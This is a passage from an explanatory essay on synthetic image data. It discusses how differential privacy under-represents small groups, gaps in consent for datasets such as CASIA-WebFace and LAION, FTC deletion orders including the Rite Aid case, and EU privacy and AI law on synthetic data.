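That is a modest drawback, but an ε of 10 is a weak formal guarantee, and it covered only the images used for fine-tuning. Similarly, a hospital that fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own scans with differential privacy would give its patients some protection but would not protect the people in LAION's photographs. Private generators for medical images also exist, and *A Systematic Review on Synthetic Medical Images Generation* describes one that lets hospitals train together without sending patient data to a central server.

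### Why small groups pay the most

Differential privacy adds noise during training to hide details that only a few images contain, while still letting the network learn what many images have in common. The noise can also hide a small group's distinctive features, because these can look much like the details of a few individuals.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 images, 10 of which show a rare group, and *C* is 1. If all the images of a group push the weights in the same direction, the majority's push is at most 990 and the rare group's is at most 10. If the noise in each direction is typically about 20, the majority's push is about 50 times as large as the noise, and the rare group's is half as large as the noise. Some of the noise averages out over many batches, but the majority's push remains 99 times as large as the rare group's. Shrinking the gradients can make this worse, because a network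 tends to fit unusual images badly, so their gradients are longer and are shrunk more.

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that differentially private training widened a gender classifier's accuracy gap between Black and white faces. In a generator, the same process would probably produce a representation gap.

Without this protection, though, models memorise unusual images especially easily, as Imagen's three copied outliers and the brain tumours suggest. Developers may therefore have to choose between exposing people from a small group and representing them badly. Collecting more real images of the group, with permission, would ease both problems, because its members would be less unusual and their shared features would stand out more from the noise.

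### Consent without copying

Privacy techniques do not secure the consent of the people photographed. A generator trained on CASIA-WebFace depends on photographs that the dataset's makers collected from the film website IMDb without permission, even if it never copies one. FFHQ is better in one respect, because its photographs come from Flickr under permissive licences. But the photographers chose those licences, and the people in the pictures may not have known about them.

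Whitney and Norman argue that synthetic data can let companies get around consent. Their example is enforcement by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has sometimes made companies that collected data deceptively delete both the data and the models trained on it. This is a much stronger deterrent than a small fine, because a company may lose its most valuable product. The FTC has used such orders in settlements with Everalbum, Amazon's Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, among others.

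Rite Aid's face-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely criminals, more often in some groups than in others. According to Whitney and Norman, the company had trained it on footage from its shops without customers' consent. They ask what would have happened if Rite Aid had used synthetic faces instead. Customers would have suffered the same false accusations, but the FTC could not have objected to how the company collected its training data. It would have had to rely only on its power to act against unfair practices. That power worked against Rite Aid, but the case was extreme and ended in a settlement, so the power's limits are still unclear.

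Deletion orders could in principle cover synthetic data too. If a company generates faces from photographs it obtained deceptively, a regulator could treat both the generator and the faces as products of the deception. But the faces would have to be traceable to the photographs. Whitney and Norman warn that tracing becomes much harder as developers mix and alter datasets, and they recommend keeping records of where data come from.

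People also lose a say in how others use data about them. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 AI developers and specialists in responsible AI, most of whom worked with text. The specialists worried that synthetic data take away people's means of controlling their own data. Someone who finds their photograph in a dataset can ask for its removal, but they can't point to anything comparable in a set of generated faces.

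Removing images from a dataset achieves little once a generator has learned from them. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links to suspected material. The new version protects people from further use of those images by anyone who switches to it, but it does not change copies already downloaded or generators already trained on the original.

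### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an image is personal data if it relates to someone whom others could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A near-copy of a patient's scan may therefore be personal data, while a face that resembles no one in particular probably is not. *Pioneering new paths*, a review of generative models in neurology, describes as a common misconception the idea that synthetic data are inherently private and that developers can disregard privacy law.

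The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, took a similar approach to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining those data from it is insignificant, and regulators have to judge this case by case. According to Kapania and colleagues, Singapore's proposed guide of July 2024 covers the benefits and risks of using synthetic data to protect privacy. They also note that a November 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included a request for developers to record how they made synthetic training data and with which models. Such records would help with the tracing problem that Whitney and Norman describe.

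The EU's AI Act treats synthetic data as a possible substitute for sensitive data. Article 10(5) allows providers of high-risk AI systems to use sensitive personal data, such as records of health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve this purpose effectively. The European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 to extend this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, while keeping the condition.

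A developer who wants to use real records therefore has to explain why generated ones are inadequate. There is a good argument that generated records are often inadequate for measuring bias. In the CompDiff study, for example, generated X-rays gave unreliable estimates of missed diagnoses. Synthetic data may also depend on the sensitive records they are meant to replace. RoentGen-v2, for instance, could not depict patients by race without real X-rays labelled by race.
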